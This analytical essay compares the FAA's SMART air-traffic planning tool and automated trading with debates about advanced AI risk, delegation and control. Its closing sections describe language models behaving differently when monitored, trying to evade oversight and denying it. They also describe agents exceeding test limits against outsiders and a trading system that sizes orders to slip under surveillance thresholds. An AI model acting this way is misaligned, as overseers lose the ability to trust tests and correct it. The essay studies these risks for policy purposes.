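Airlines publicly welcomed the FAA's SMART planning tool. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* quotes the head of United saying that it could greatly reduce delays and cancellations in bad weather, and the head of Delta saying that his airline was helping to develop it. They may have been less comfortable in private. Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says that a few days before the launch airlines still couldn't find out whether they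 could opt out.

### Who can turn down a SMART recommendation

The FAA's specialists can hold back a SMART recommendation, and local managers can decline one that reaches them. Buckendorf told KUNR that "the machine never makes a decision", which is true if the system works this way.

Controllers who handle the resulting traffic have no explicit role in the chain of approval. In October lawmakers asked whether controllers and traffic specialists could override a suggestion after their facility's managers had accepted it. Airways Magazine's *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System* describes this as a more specific question than the one the FAA had answered, which was whether managers could decline a suggestion.

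The FAA's statements also leave unclear how much choice airlines would have. Bedford told a Senate hearing earlier in the year that the FAA needed to manage traffic itself instead of letting airlines "simply schedule however they want", as quoted in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. That suggests a tool for directing airlines, but at the House hearing on 1 December he described SMART as a way to help them find better routes for the plans they file, according to MeriTalk. A dispatcher can ignore SMART as easily as Flyways if it only advises airlines before they file, but the airline has much less choice if SMART's recommendations lead to new slots or required routes.

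### What the early figures show

All 180 reroutes that the FAA announced in November were in the Washington area (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*). Based on the agency's averages, they saved a total of 30 hours and just over 14,000 gallons of fuel. They averaged fewer than four flights a day over the first 50 days, at three airports that together handle well over a thousand flights a day.

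A small number is not a bad sign in a cautious trial. But the saving is an estimate, because it depends on what would have happened to each flight otherwise, and the announcement gave no comparison with similar flights planned without SMART. An average over rerouted flights also omits the effects on other flights. A flight can save 10 minutes without delaying anyone if it uses airspace that would otherwise have stayed empty, but if it moves ahead of another flight in a queue, as in the storm example, it delays the passengers on that flight.

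Bedford gave the House hearing a more striking example. A storm had moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, and 19 flights bound for Reagan National had to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it. The example is a reasonable account of the tool's purpose, but the benefit it describes is hypothetical. The FAA could test the claim by running the software on the data available before that storm and others, including some that turned out to be harmless, and counting both false alarms and successes.

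### The dispute over testing

On the day of the launch, Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called on the FAA to suspend SMART immediately. Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'* quotes him as saying he had learned that day that controllers had not helped design the system or been trained on it before its adoption.

The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, was more restrained. It told WWNO that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and so could not comment on the system's effect on the workforce. The union did not call SMART unsafe, but its statement means that the FAA launched the tool without the union's help, while at least one large airline was helping to develop it.

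On 9 October, 25 lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART around Washington and to answer their questions by 19 October. According to Airways Magazine, they asked whether the agency had formally decided that the system was ready for service, whether it had completed a signed safety risk document, and whether it had shortened any reviews to meet the launch date. They also asked which models SMART used, how anyone had checked their accuracy, and how the system performed in severe weather or with faulty data. AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* reported that they also asked who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to an accident or a near miss.

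FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reports that several sources had told the lawmakers that frontline safety workers learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. On 13 October, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that they also questioned the decision to begin in some of the country's most congested airspace instead of somewhere simpler.

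Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, replied on television that SMART was essentially "dumb AI" and that controllers remained in charge, Shepardson reports in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*. The FAA said it was still testing the system and training employees. It did not pause use of the system, and it did not address the questions about testing and training when it announced the national extension four weeks later.

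Some of the criticism may be misdirected. The House Democrats worried that SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information, or produce convincing falsehoods. That problem is best known in language models, but the FAA describes SMART as a tool for predicting traffic. An answer to the question about which models SMART uses would help settle whether this concern applies. Dave Riley, a retired FAA controller, told WWNO that he wasn't worried about the software going rogue, because people still keep the aircraft apart. He considered the shortage of controllers a bigger problem and doubted that SMART would do much about it.

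Duffy's reply also leaves the safety question open. Controllers separate the aircraft that reach their airspace, but planning affects how many reach it at once. If a forecast overstates how many flights an airport can handle in a storm, too many will arrive and controllers will have to hold some in the air or divert them. They would probably do so safely, but with more work and less room for error.

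Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on 24 November, criticising the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system". They asked for the data behind the FAA's validation and cited reports that the agency might have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly. A week later, Bedford told the House hearing that the agency had extended SMART because aviation companies and other users wanted to test it on routes outside the capital region. He also said the project had its own safety officer.

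AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* reported that the lawmakers also asked what safeguards would keep air traffic control running if SMART failed. As long as SMART affects only a handful of flights a day, planners can easily do without it. But if it fits more flights into the same airspace, an outage on a busy day would leave planners with a schedule they might not be able to manage by older methods.

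## The view that the problems are already here

Some writers on AI think that society already has the problems others expect from future machines, and trading is their main evidence. They start from the authority that people have given to programs, which can be great even when the programs are simple. None of them sets out the whole case step by step, but their works together support this argument:

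1. Programs hold real authority. They commit large sums of money without anyone approving each step.
2. Programs act faster than their owners can follow, so a mistake can do most of its damage before anyone understands it.
3. Competition rewards handing over more. A firm that keeps a person in charge of each decision loses business to firms that don't.
4. Serious harm has already followed, although the programs were not intelligent, nobody meant to cause it and no machine had made a sudden leap in ability.

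If these premises are true, the problems come from delegation and can arise long before anyone builds an advanced AI.

The first premise is hard to dispute in trading. Davey (2017) reported in *The Financial World of AI* that algorithms managed over half of the trading volume in American shares. The premise is weaker in flight planning, where people carry out most plans. But dispatchers cannot overrule the software that checks their flight plans, so some planning programs have real authority too.

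### Programs that outrun their owners

Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, studies the risks of AI in finance. In *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, Wellman (2016) named three things that set trading algorithms apart. They react far faster than people. They apply their models, whether programmed or learned, to circumstances that people may not have anticipated. And a firm can copy the same method across securities and exchanges worldwide. A year later he told Davey that trading agents also adapt to their surroundings, which makes them even harder to control.

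Copying makes the other two properties more dangerous. A human trader who misreads the market on an unusual morning might make one bad purchase. If a firm runs the same program on 500 different stocks, the program can make the same mistake in all 500 before the trader could finish reading the news.

Knight Capital's loss in 2012 is the usual example. Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, trace it to a technician who forgot to copy new code to a server. By their account, the firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. That was enough time to notice a problem, but not enough for Knight's staff to find the cause and stop it.

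### Why rivals hand over more

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy give the fullest defence of the third premise. Their survey, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks. One proposal they review is an "oracle", an AGI that would only answer questions, leaving all decisions to people.

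Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that an oracle AI would stay confined to answering questions for long, because its owners could achieve more by letting it act. They point to high-frequency trading, where programs already decide too quickly for a person to take part. Even investors with longer horizons gain from being faster than their competitors, and a program that draws on more kinds of knowledge should also trade better. They therefore expect financial firms to adopt most advances towards AGI quickly, leaving people little chance to vet each decision.

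They generalise from this, arguing that autonomous systems will probably come to dominate any broad field with "high stakes, adversarial decision making and a need to act rapidly". If one side uses them, its opponents may have little choice but to do the same. Their other example is war, where some systems that shoot down incoming missiles already give the operator only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. The American military was also planning for operators who supervise robotic weapons instead of ordering each attack.

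Trading firms have let machines act alone where a mistake could be ruinous, and most did so willingly because it was profitable. This refutes the common reassurance that people would never do so. But it doesn't show that people will hand over control to a machine they don't understand, because the programs with the most freedom in today's markets tend to be simple ones that their owners can predict.

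The forecast about finance has also fared poorly so far. More than ten years after the survey appeared, the Bank of England saw little sign of complex AI in core trading, partly because firms found such AI hard to predict. Firms that would bear the losses themselves have a strong reason to be careful, which works against the pressure to keep up with rivals.

This caution is not universal. Hammond and colleagues note that groups of advanced AI agents, though still rare, already trade assets worth millions of dollars. The caution may also last only as long as the agents remain unreliable. If one firm found an agent it could trust and made large profits with it, the others would face the choice that Sotala and Yampolskiy describe. Firms have largely resisted the pressure so far, but nobody knows how much longer they will.

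### How advice can turn into authority

Flight planning meets fewer of the three conditions. Mistakes are expensive, but planners usually have minutes or hours to decide, and airlines have no reason to race each other for slots. Sotala and Yampolskiy's argument therefore implies that there should be less delegation in planning than in trading, which matches the record, though two fields are too few to prove the argument.

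Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe a slower way for a machine to gain control, which fits flight planning better. People who receive a machine's advice may lack the time, confidence or motivation to check it. Their example is APACHE, a program that advises doctors. As doctors come to trust it, they may follow its recommendations routinely and find them difficult to challenge, until the program in effect makes the clinical decisions. They present this as a danger and have no evidence that it has happened.

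Fear of blame can push people the same way. Officials often follow procedures to the letter so that nobody can fault them for using their own judgment, and following a machine's recommendation would protect them even better. If a local air traffic manager rejects a rerouting suggestion from SMART and 12 flights are late, she will have to explain why she rejected it, whereas if she had accepted it, she could say that she followed the system. She might therefore accept a suggestion that she thinks is slightly worse than the alternative.

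So far there is little sign of this in aviation, and dispatchers turned down most of Flyways' suggestions in its first trial. The FAA could check for it with SMART by occasionally giving managers suggestions it knows are bad.

### Harm without intelligence

The fourth premise matters most to people who think that today's programs are too stupid to be dangerous. Chiodo and Müller use the term "algorithmic collision" for harm that occurs when programs interact, often without their developers knowing about each other. In their simplest case, two booksellers on Amazon in 2011 each used a program to set the price of the same biology book once a day.

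The first seller's program charged 0.9963 times the other's price, presumably to be slightly cheaper. The second charged 1.270589 times the first one's price, perhaps because the seller had no copy and planned to buy the cheaper one if an order came in. Each rule makes sense alone. Together they multiplied the price every day by

0.9963 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.266

or an increase of about 27 percent, which doubles the price roughly every three days. It reached $23,698,655.93 before one of the sellers noticed and stepped in.

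Nobody was hurt, and probably nobody bought the book. But the case shows that such a failure can happen without intelligence or speed. The programs acted only once a day, so the sellers had weeks to correct them. They didn't because they had stopped looking, and not having to look is a large part of what people want from automation.

The flash crash of May 2010 did far more damage but is a less clear example. Hammond and colleagues use it to illustrate feedback loops among agents, and argue that competition forces firms to use programs much faster than the people overseeing them. They also note later research which found that high-frequency programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. Chiodo and Müller say that a trader who placed orders he meant to cancel helped to trigger it. The crash supports the claim that simple programs can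 make a bad situation much worse, but Knight is better evidence that serious harm can occur when nobody is doing anything wrong on purpose.

### A precedent for gradual loss of control

Many accounts of AI catastrophe begin with a machine that quickly becomes superintelligent and takes over. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes this from gradual loss of control, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until some event sets off a catastrophe that no single machine is responsible for and nobody intends. Chin pairs each kind of risk with a historical precedent, using the 1973 military coup in Chile for the sudden kind and the flash crash for the gradual kind.

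Chin points out that the market collapsed within minutes, but firms had moved to automated trading over years, in small steps. He concludes that the slow spread of ordinary systems through an institution that comes to depend on them can lead to a sudden disaster, even without a sudden advance in AI.

Chin acknowledges that the flash crash killed no one and did not reduce human autonomy. It also does not resemble the scenario he maps, in which AI takes over so much work that people can no longer earn enough to live on. Prices largely recovered in less than half an hour, whereas a real loss of control would be hard to reverse.

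Society's dependence on automated trading is a closer parallel to losing control of AI than the crash is. Hardly anyone has a reason to give up automated trading, since it saves investors money and firms could not compete without it. Chin similarly argues that the risk from capable AI is difficult to prevent at its source because people want the benefits, and that most of the work has to go into managing how society uses the technology. But people also depend on electricity and have not lost control of it. Calling trading an early case of lost control would require evidence that regulators and exchanges could no longer change how the market works even if they wanted to.

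### A weak claim and a strong one

People who say that the problems are already here may mean only that trading and flight planning systems have the same kinds of problems as those forecast for AI. Or they may be making a stronger claim, that solving the problems in these systems would prepare society for advanced AI.

The evidence for the weak claim is good, at least in trading. Knight's loss shows that a system can act faster than the people in charge of it can respond, and the race for speed shows that competition penalises anyone who slows down. In flight planning, the problems are milder, and some are still forecasts.

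The strong claim needs much more support. Wellman comes closest to making it, but he expresses it only as a hope. He told Davey that by studying how to regulate today's agents, researchers might "learn some lessons that we can then later apply when the superintelligence comes along".

He bases this hope on the possibility that trading programs could become more dangerous by degrees. Wellman describes four levels of behaviour for a program that profits from price differences. At the first level, it only looks for them. At the second, it deliberately moves prices to widen them. At the third, it creates new ones, for example by inventing financial products, and at the fourth, it maliciously subverts the market. A program could move up through these levels with the same goal, needing only more ability and fewer restraints. Wellman suggests that researchers build public versions that search for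 such opportunities but never trade, to give early warning of what private programs might be finding. If that worked for trading programs, something similar might work for more capable systems.

Chiodo and Müller also propose measures that would apply to simple and advanced systems alike, including a register of algorithms and licences for those who develop or deploy them. Part of their reasoning is that halving the number of programs from 100 to 50 cuts the number of pairs that might interact badly by about three-quarters, from 4,950 to 1,225. This is true however intelligent the programs are. But the calculation assumes that every pair is equally risky, and one pair of very capable agents could matter more than thousands of pairs of simple ones.

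Other writers who use trading as a warning are less hopeful about the strong claim. Hammond and colleagues say that reducing the risks of less advanced technology will not necessarily reduce those of advanced agents. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a consensus that external restrictions on an AGI might gain time while it is fairly limited, but would be useless against a truly superintelligent one. A kill switch, which cancels a trading program's orders and stops it from sending more, is such a restriction.

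### One description, different causes

The main objection to the strong claim is that two problems can share a description and have different causes. Knight's program did something its owners did not want because it was running faulty code. An AI that understood its owners' wishes and worked against them would also fit that description, but the more careful installation that would have saved Knight would not prevent this.

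Those who see today's systems as early cases can answer that several of the causes lie with people. Firms compete, value speed and stop checking what usually works, whatever kind of machine they use. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that a powerful AGI could threaten humanity without being hostile, merely by being indifferent to what people value. The selling program of May 2010 was indifferent in this sense, since its rule ignored the price.

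This answer works for some of the six problems but not for others. Frequent batch auctions would remove the reward for speed for an AI agent as much as for a simple program, and a rule about who must pay when a system causes a loss would also apply to both. But Knight's program could not detect that it was being tested. Tests that would have caught its fault could miss a fault in an agent that behaved well only while it was being watched.

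## The view that these are ordinary risks with known remedies

A more careful installation would have saved Knight Capital. Some writers think most failures of automated systems similarly happen because people built, tested or supervised the system badly, and that institutions can learn to do better. They expect much the same to be true of advanced AI.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University (no relation to Knight Capital). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They see AI as a tool that people can and should control, and think this requires no drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs.

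### Control without shared values

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that debates about controlling AI concentrate too much on two extremes. One is to align a system, so that it acts as its developers and users intend, and then trust it with safety decisions. The other is to have a person approve every action. This loses most of the benefit of automation, so the person either approves actions without really checking them or is beaten by a less safe competitor.

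Engineers already use several methods to limit these risks. Auditors can examine a system before its release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring software can alert a person when something unusual happens. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and a circuit breaker stops a system that crosses a set threshold. The principle of least privilege, from computer security, gives a program access only to what its task requires. Designers can also make a system's actions reversible.

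Some of these remedies would have applied to Knight. The firm lost about $10 million a minute, so a circuit breaker set at $5 million would have stopped the program after about half a minute, if the firm could measure its losses that quickly. Least privilege could have capped the number of shares the program could buy. Neither measure requires a program to understand or care about what its owners want. Reversibility is harder to arrange in trading than in flight planning, because the other party to a completed trade expects to keep it, while planners can usually change a route before departure.

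Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on a system's values because they distinguish its capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. They think people can prevent a capable system from acquiring dangerous power. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will acquire power whatever anyone does, so everything depends on its values. But a system has to perform reliably in minor tasks before an organisation trusts it with important ones, and a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at the minor tasks.

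People who hold this view accept that humans are too slow for some tasks, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, but say that engineers are good at building narrow automatic tools for the fast parts while people control the whole system. High-frequency trading only partly fits this description. A firm's staff set the limits for its own programs, and exchanges can halt trading, but nobody runs the whole market as an operator runs a reactor.

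In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The Bank of England found in November 2026 that recent incidents had shown how difficult AI agents were to control, which casts doubt on that claim. Perhaps firms had applied the right methods badly, but then applying them well would be harder than the guide suggests.

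### Caution in adopting new systems

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that organisations will be slow to use complex AI where mistakes have serious consequences. In earlier work with colleagues, they compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques.

One of their examples shows why caution makes sense. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The information it used in testing included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which happens only after the doctor has recognised the illness.

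Trading firms have been similarly cautious, giving the most freedom to simple programs. Aviation fits this pattern less well, because the FAA extended SMART nationwide while it was still validating the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing before that extension, say that the industry has held AI to existing safety standards, mainly because regulators can penalise companies that fall short.

A defender of the essay could fairly reply that SMART only makes recommendations, and that risks vary widely between tasks in the same field. But this means that even in a field as careful as aviation, an agency can adopt a system quickly if it does not consider the task safety-critical.

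Narayanan and Kapoor also don't think slowness is always good. Their AI as Normal Technology guide cites air traffic control as an institution stuck with mid-20th-century technology, at enormous cost.

### Why a race can end

Competition is the main reason to expect firms to hand over more control than is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that companies sometimes compete by neglecting safety, and they name early aviation, mining, steamboats and meatpacking as industries where this happened because other people bore the consequences. Passengers can't easily judge whether an aircraft is safe, so an airline may gain nothing by being careful. Companies stop competing this way once regulators make them bear the consequences of poor safety through inspections, standards or liability.

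Knight bore the cost of its mistake. According to Baxter and Cartlidge, its shares lost 75 percent of their value, and within six months it needed a rescue by other Wall Street firms to avoid bankruptcy. Any firm that watched this had a strong reason to check its own software. But the losses in the flash crash of May 2010 fell on whoever happened to sell at the wrong moment. A firm whose program makes a crash worse may even profit from it, so it has little financial reason to change.

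Narayanan and Kapoor say this is where regulators have to act. As an example, they say the flash crash led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. But they mention trading only briefly. Their *At a glance* lists applications of the framework up to August 2026, including software engineering and legal services, but no essay on trading or aviation.

They also explain why some industries learn faster than others. Harm caused by a vehicle is fairly easy to trace to a faulty product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. The harms of social media are much harder to attribute, and regulators have been slow to act on them. By this standard, Knight's loss resembles a transport accident, while the flash crash is closer to social media because people still disagree about its cause.

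### Markets compared with airspace

Baxter and Cartlidge ask what high-frequency trading could learn from aviation. They see several parallels besides the supervisory role that pilots and traders now share. Airlines compete for the best slots, as traders do for brief price differences. Regulators in both fields try to keep the system safe and efficient while letting companies make money. In both, automation sometimes puzzles the people in charge of it.

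The differences mostly favour aviation. Runways are limited, so aircraft have to queue, and pilots, controllers and airlines have to cooperate. Air traffic controllers are independent of the airlines, but the people who oversee trades have an interest in exploiting anything that goes wrong. If one firm's program starts selling too cheaply, other programs will buy from it and deepen its losses before anyone diagnoses the fault.

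Aviation also changes far more slowly than trading. Engineers conceived one system for exchanging data with aircraft in 1975, but it became mandatory for aircraft flying under visual rules in Europe only in 2005. Traders typically introduced new algorithms every few weeks.

Baxter and Cartlidge draw these lessons:

| Aviation | High-frequency trading in 2013 | Lesson for trading |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty equipment can shut itself down, but pilots and controllers agree on an emergency landing | American regulators had just called for kill switches | Let one faulty system stop automatically, but have people coordinate the closure of an exchange or market |
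| Runways force aircraft to queue | Trades can follow one another within microseconds | Consider a minimum resting time for trades |
| Warning systems alert pilots to nearby aircraft | Traders notice a failure only when its effects are large | Make failures obvious at once, and train people for rare emergencies |
| Flight recorders preserve evidence | Regulators lacked data on orders that never became trades | Keep complete records, including who placed each order |
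| Regulators have explicit safety objectives | Regulators focus on protecting investors | Pay attention to the safety of the market, and enforce existing rules |
| Onboard software has to meet recognised standards | Firms replace algorithms with little outside checking | Require certification or evidence of testing |
| Regulators need to update pilot training as manual skills fade | Rules can fall behind the technology | Review regularly whether the rules still work |
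| Independent investigators report on accidents | Regulators investigated the flash crash themselves, and critics called their report late and inaccurate | Have outsiders assess what went wrong |

Their own account of Knight shows why independent investigation matters. Nine months after the loss, the best explanation they could find came from Nanex, a research firm that had studied the trading records. Nanex inferred that Knight had accidentally released its test software into the live market, where the software kept buying at the higher price and selling at the lower one. Chiodo and Müller later traced the loss to a technician who had failed to copy new code to a server. A firm that believed Nanex would have kept test software out of the live market but might not have checked that updates had reached every server.

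Baxter and Cartlidge warn against blindly copying aviation's safety practices. Following a checklist can make an emergency worse, as it did on Swissair Flight 111. Limiting time at the screen keeps air traffic controllers alert, but even a well-rested trader can't follow thousands of trades a second.

### Existing powers over aviation

If AI is an ordinary risk, the bodies that regulate each industry may be able to handle it. Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) make this case for the near term in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They think that a new AI agency would take years to fund and staff, and that it is easier to teach aviation experts about AI than to teach AI experts about every industry that uses it.

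A case study of the FAA found that the agency probably needs few, if any, new legal powers to regulate AI. It can already test and approve air traffic control systems, certify aircraft and license pilots, whatever technology is involved. Its methods are less ready. The FAA approves software partly by checking that it gives the same result every time and by tracing each requirement through the program, and both are difficult with a model that has learned from data. The agency also appears to lack the necessary AI experts, and watchdogs have complained for years that it poorly supervises the outside parties to which it delegates some aircraft certification.

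Corrigan and colleagues also note a possible conflict of interest, because the FAA both runs and regulates air traffic control and often helps develop ground systems that it later certifies. The agency is now in a similar position with SMART, which it commissioned, uses and is responsible for validating. The FAA therefore has the power to require better evidence about SMART, but it would also have to provide that evidence.

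### What should happen if the view is right

If these are ordinary risks, a serious failure should lead to new rules or practices that make the same failure rarer or less damaging. The view would be hard to defend if trading firms kept losing hundreds of millions of dollars to bad software installations, or if markets kept crashing as deeply as in 2010 after regulators had acted.

A series of failures with different causes would be harder to interpret, because it could be taken to show either that institutions had learned from each failure or that they were always one failure behind. Baxter and Cartlidge describe an early example from 5 May 2011, a day short of a year after the flash crash, when the price of Brent crude oil fell by a record 13 percent within the day, copper fell 5 percent and cotton fell 8 percent. This was the same failure returning if the failure is defined as a crash in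 any market with fast automated trading, but not if it is defined as a crash in American shares. Baxter and Cartlidge thought the new circuit breakers might prevent a crash identical to the flash crash, but not one that spread from shares to currencies.

### Learning after the damage

An obvious objection is that this kind of learning begins only after someone has been hurt. Even aviation, which learns better than most industries, doesn't always learn from the first accident in time to prevent a second. Boeing changed the flight software on its 737 Max in a way that made it harder for pilots to override, and launched it without adequate notice or training. According to Corrigan and colleagues, the changes played a direct role in two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

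Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which means preparing to limit damage and recover from it, even without knowing exactly what will go wrong. The journalist Derek Thompson, who discussed their essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), was not persuaded that this is enough. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, he accepts that AI will affect jobs slowly but thinks its dangers are different, because AI develops abilities that even its makers don't foresee. He thinks this could justify extraordinary rules to keep dangerous products off the market.

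*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) replies that such restrictions would gain only a few months, because freely available models soon catch up with the best ones. It favours putting the effort into defences instead, such as helping hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their own software. But it concedes that earlier transitions were not "smooth or painless", and that governments have done little to build resilience because they are bad at ordinary policymaking. This is a serious concession, because the paper holds that ordinary policymaking can handle the risks, and known remedies protect people only once someone applies them.

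Another objection is that aviation owes its safety to slow change and physical limits, which trading lacks. Baxter and Cartlidge's proposals would impose similar constraints by rule, with a minimum resting time for orders in place of runway limits and a testing requirement in place of long development times. In 2010, prices stabilised only after an automatic five-second pause in futures trading, so artificial limits can probably help. They are easier to evade than physical ones, though, because traders can move to an exchange that doesn't impose them. Baxter and Cartlidge therefore want exchanges to coordinate their circuit breakers.

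### Whether slow adoption makes AI normal

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an online essay, directly attacks the whole position. Its author grants that organisations may adopt AI slowly, but argues that slow adoption is a fact about organisations and reveals little about AI. The companies that develop AI are racing each other, and even those that care about safety may feel they must move fast to get ahead of less careful rivals. A system can be dangerous even if it rarely makes errors, because one could be enough. The author also thinks that people have already given AI access to important decisions, and cites its wide use by the American armed forces.

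The military example is a weaker reply to Narayanan and Kapoor than it looks, because they explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. They also worry more about races to deploy AI than about races to develop it, and a race between AI developers does not force banks or airlines to be reckless. Few British financial firms give their agents broad autonomy, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor on this point.

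The critic's objection about deception is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor call a system that behaves well only until it gains enough power "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. The critic replies that models get harder to interpret as they get more capable, and that the problem may have no solution. If the critic is right, the tests and audits that much of the ordinary approach depends on could be worth little.

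Narayanan and Kapoor respond that better AI also helps to detect deception, that developers can examine a system's internal workings, and that many defences lie outside the system. A loss limit would stop a deceptive trading program as surely as a faulty one, as long as the program could not change or get around it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in the AI as Normal Technology guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

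## The view that advanced AI differs in kind

Knight Capital's program could not have changed or bypassed a loss limit because it could only send orders. People who think advanced AI differs in kind expect future systems to be far less confined, so they doubt that we can learn much about those systems from the record of today's programs.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating catastrophic risks from AI, warns against inferring future risks only from past experience, which it calls the Lucretius problem. A town makes this mistake when it builds its flood wall to the height of the worst flood on record. The warning applies to anyone who judges AI agents by Knight's loss, but it doesn't show that the agents will be worse, which would require saying what is different about them.

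The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, tries to do this for markets. He presented the paper in August at Jackson Hole, an annual central bankers' conference in Wyoming. He denies that handing decisions to an AI agent is just "more sophisticated algorithmic trading". He also calls his policy ideas speculative, says he is describing an adverse scenario, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance will probably outweigh the risks.

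His case combines three differences, and a system could have one of them without the others:

| Older program | Advanced system | Problems this would make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Follows rules that people wrote | Learns its behaviour from data | Incomplete goals, strategies nobody designed, unclear blame |
| Does one task | Can do many | Strategies nobody designed, harm among sound systems, pressure to compete |
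| Ignores its overseers | May predict what they check and act on that | Ways around checks, too little time to correct mistakes |

### Behaviour learned from data

Anyone who read the rule behind the 2010 E-mini sale could see what it left out. Developers write a neural network's structure and training procedure, but training sets the numbers that determine what the network does. Engineers can record every step of a decision and still be unable to explain it. If a network rejects a loan application, they may find that a higher income would have changed the result without learning how the network arrived at the rejection.

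Brunnermeier gives an example from trading. A firm trains a system on data from decades of falling interest rates to earn the best return for the risk it takes. When rates fall, existing bonds become more valuable because they pay more than new ones, and long-dated bonds gain the most. The system may therefore learn simply to hold long-dated bonds, and then keep holding them when rates begin to rise.

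The size of the loss depends on the bonds' duration, which measures how strongly their price responds to interest rates:

price change in percent ≈ −duration × change in rates in percentage points

If a bond has a duration of 15, a one-point fall in interest rates raises its price by about 15 percent, and a two-point rise lowers it by about 30 percent. Suppose one trading system has learned to forecast rates and buys long-dated bonds only when it expects rates to fall, while another has learned to always buy them. Both would do well in decades when rates mostly fell, and the firm might not be able to tell them apart until rates rose.

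AI researchers call this inner misalignment, where a system has learned a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. In outer misalignment, the stated goal is wrong, as it was in the E-mini sale. A better instruction would have fixed the selling program but would not fix the bond trader, whose instruction was reasonable. Blame is also harder to assign when investigators can't find a faulty line of code or a careless technician. Brunnermeier adds that the organisations that build or use such a system remain accountable for it.

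An ordinary test on data from the 1970s might catch this particular fault, because interest rates rose for much of that decade and the system would probably lose money. But someone would have to suspect the fault first, and nobody can list every pattern in decades of data that a system might have mistaken for its goal.

### General ability

Knight's program could only trade shares, so the loss it caused was enormous but of a predictable kind. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a newer form of automation, in which agents built on language models search for goods and services, negotiate over them and pay for them with little or no human involvement.

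An agent with such broad abilities has more ways to get around a limit. If it reaches its trading limit, it might open an account elsewhere, rewrite the program that enforces the limit, or persuade an employee to raise it. Its owners can prevent this by denying it access to email, accounts and code, but the agent is much less useful without that access.

Brunnermeier cites two incidents from 2026 in which AI agents exceeded the limits of their security tests and took unauthorised action against outsiders. Knight's program could not have failed in this way, however badly anyone installed it. The testers had turned off some of the usual safeguards, and neither test involved trading, so the incidents don't show how often a bank's agent would do the same.

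General ability could also increase the pressure on firms to delegate more to AI. Brunnermeier describes two loops. In one, firms delegate more to AI, developers learn from that use and improve the systems, and firms then delegate still more. In the other, interactions among many agents make markets too complicated for people to follow, which gives firms another reason to rely on agents. He has no measurements of either, and the caution of British financial firms suggests that both are still weak in trading.

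### Systems that model their overseers

Unlike Knight's program, some AI models can change their behaviour when they see signs of monitoring. Brunnermeier cites experiments in which language models did this, tried to disable or evade oversight, and denied it when questioned. The experimenters set out to provoke this behaviour, so the results show that it is possible but not that it is common. He concludes that passing a test before release may be weaker evidence of how such a system will behave afterwards.

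A trading system might learn which trades attract a regulator's attention. If surveillance software flags every order above 10,000 shares, a system that earns more when nobody interferes may learn to send orders for 9,900. This requires no malice, and human traders do similar things. A more capable system could find gaps in surveillance that the regulator doesn't know about.

This is the most serious of the three differences, because people would use tests and audits to discover the other faults. A system that behaved well until a firm depended on it would also leave less time to correct the damage.

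Brunnermeier illustrates all three by comparing AI with medicine. Regulators can license a drug after a limited set of trials because the drug stays the same, has a limited range of effects and cannot falsify evidence about itself. An AI agent may change with every update, do more as its abilities grow, and mislead its examiners. He therefore wants approval to be revocable and renewed with each version, and supervisors to have a more capable model than any that firms may release. Few regulators could obtain such a model today. Developers could lend them new models early, but the regulators would then depend on the companies they were supposed to check.

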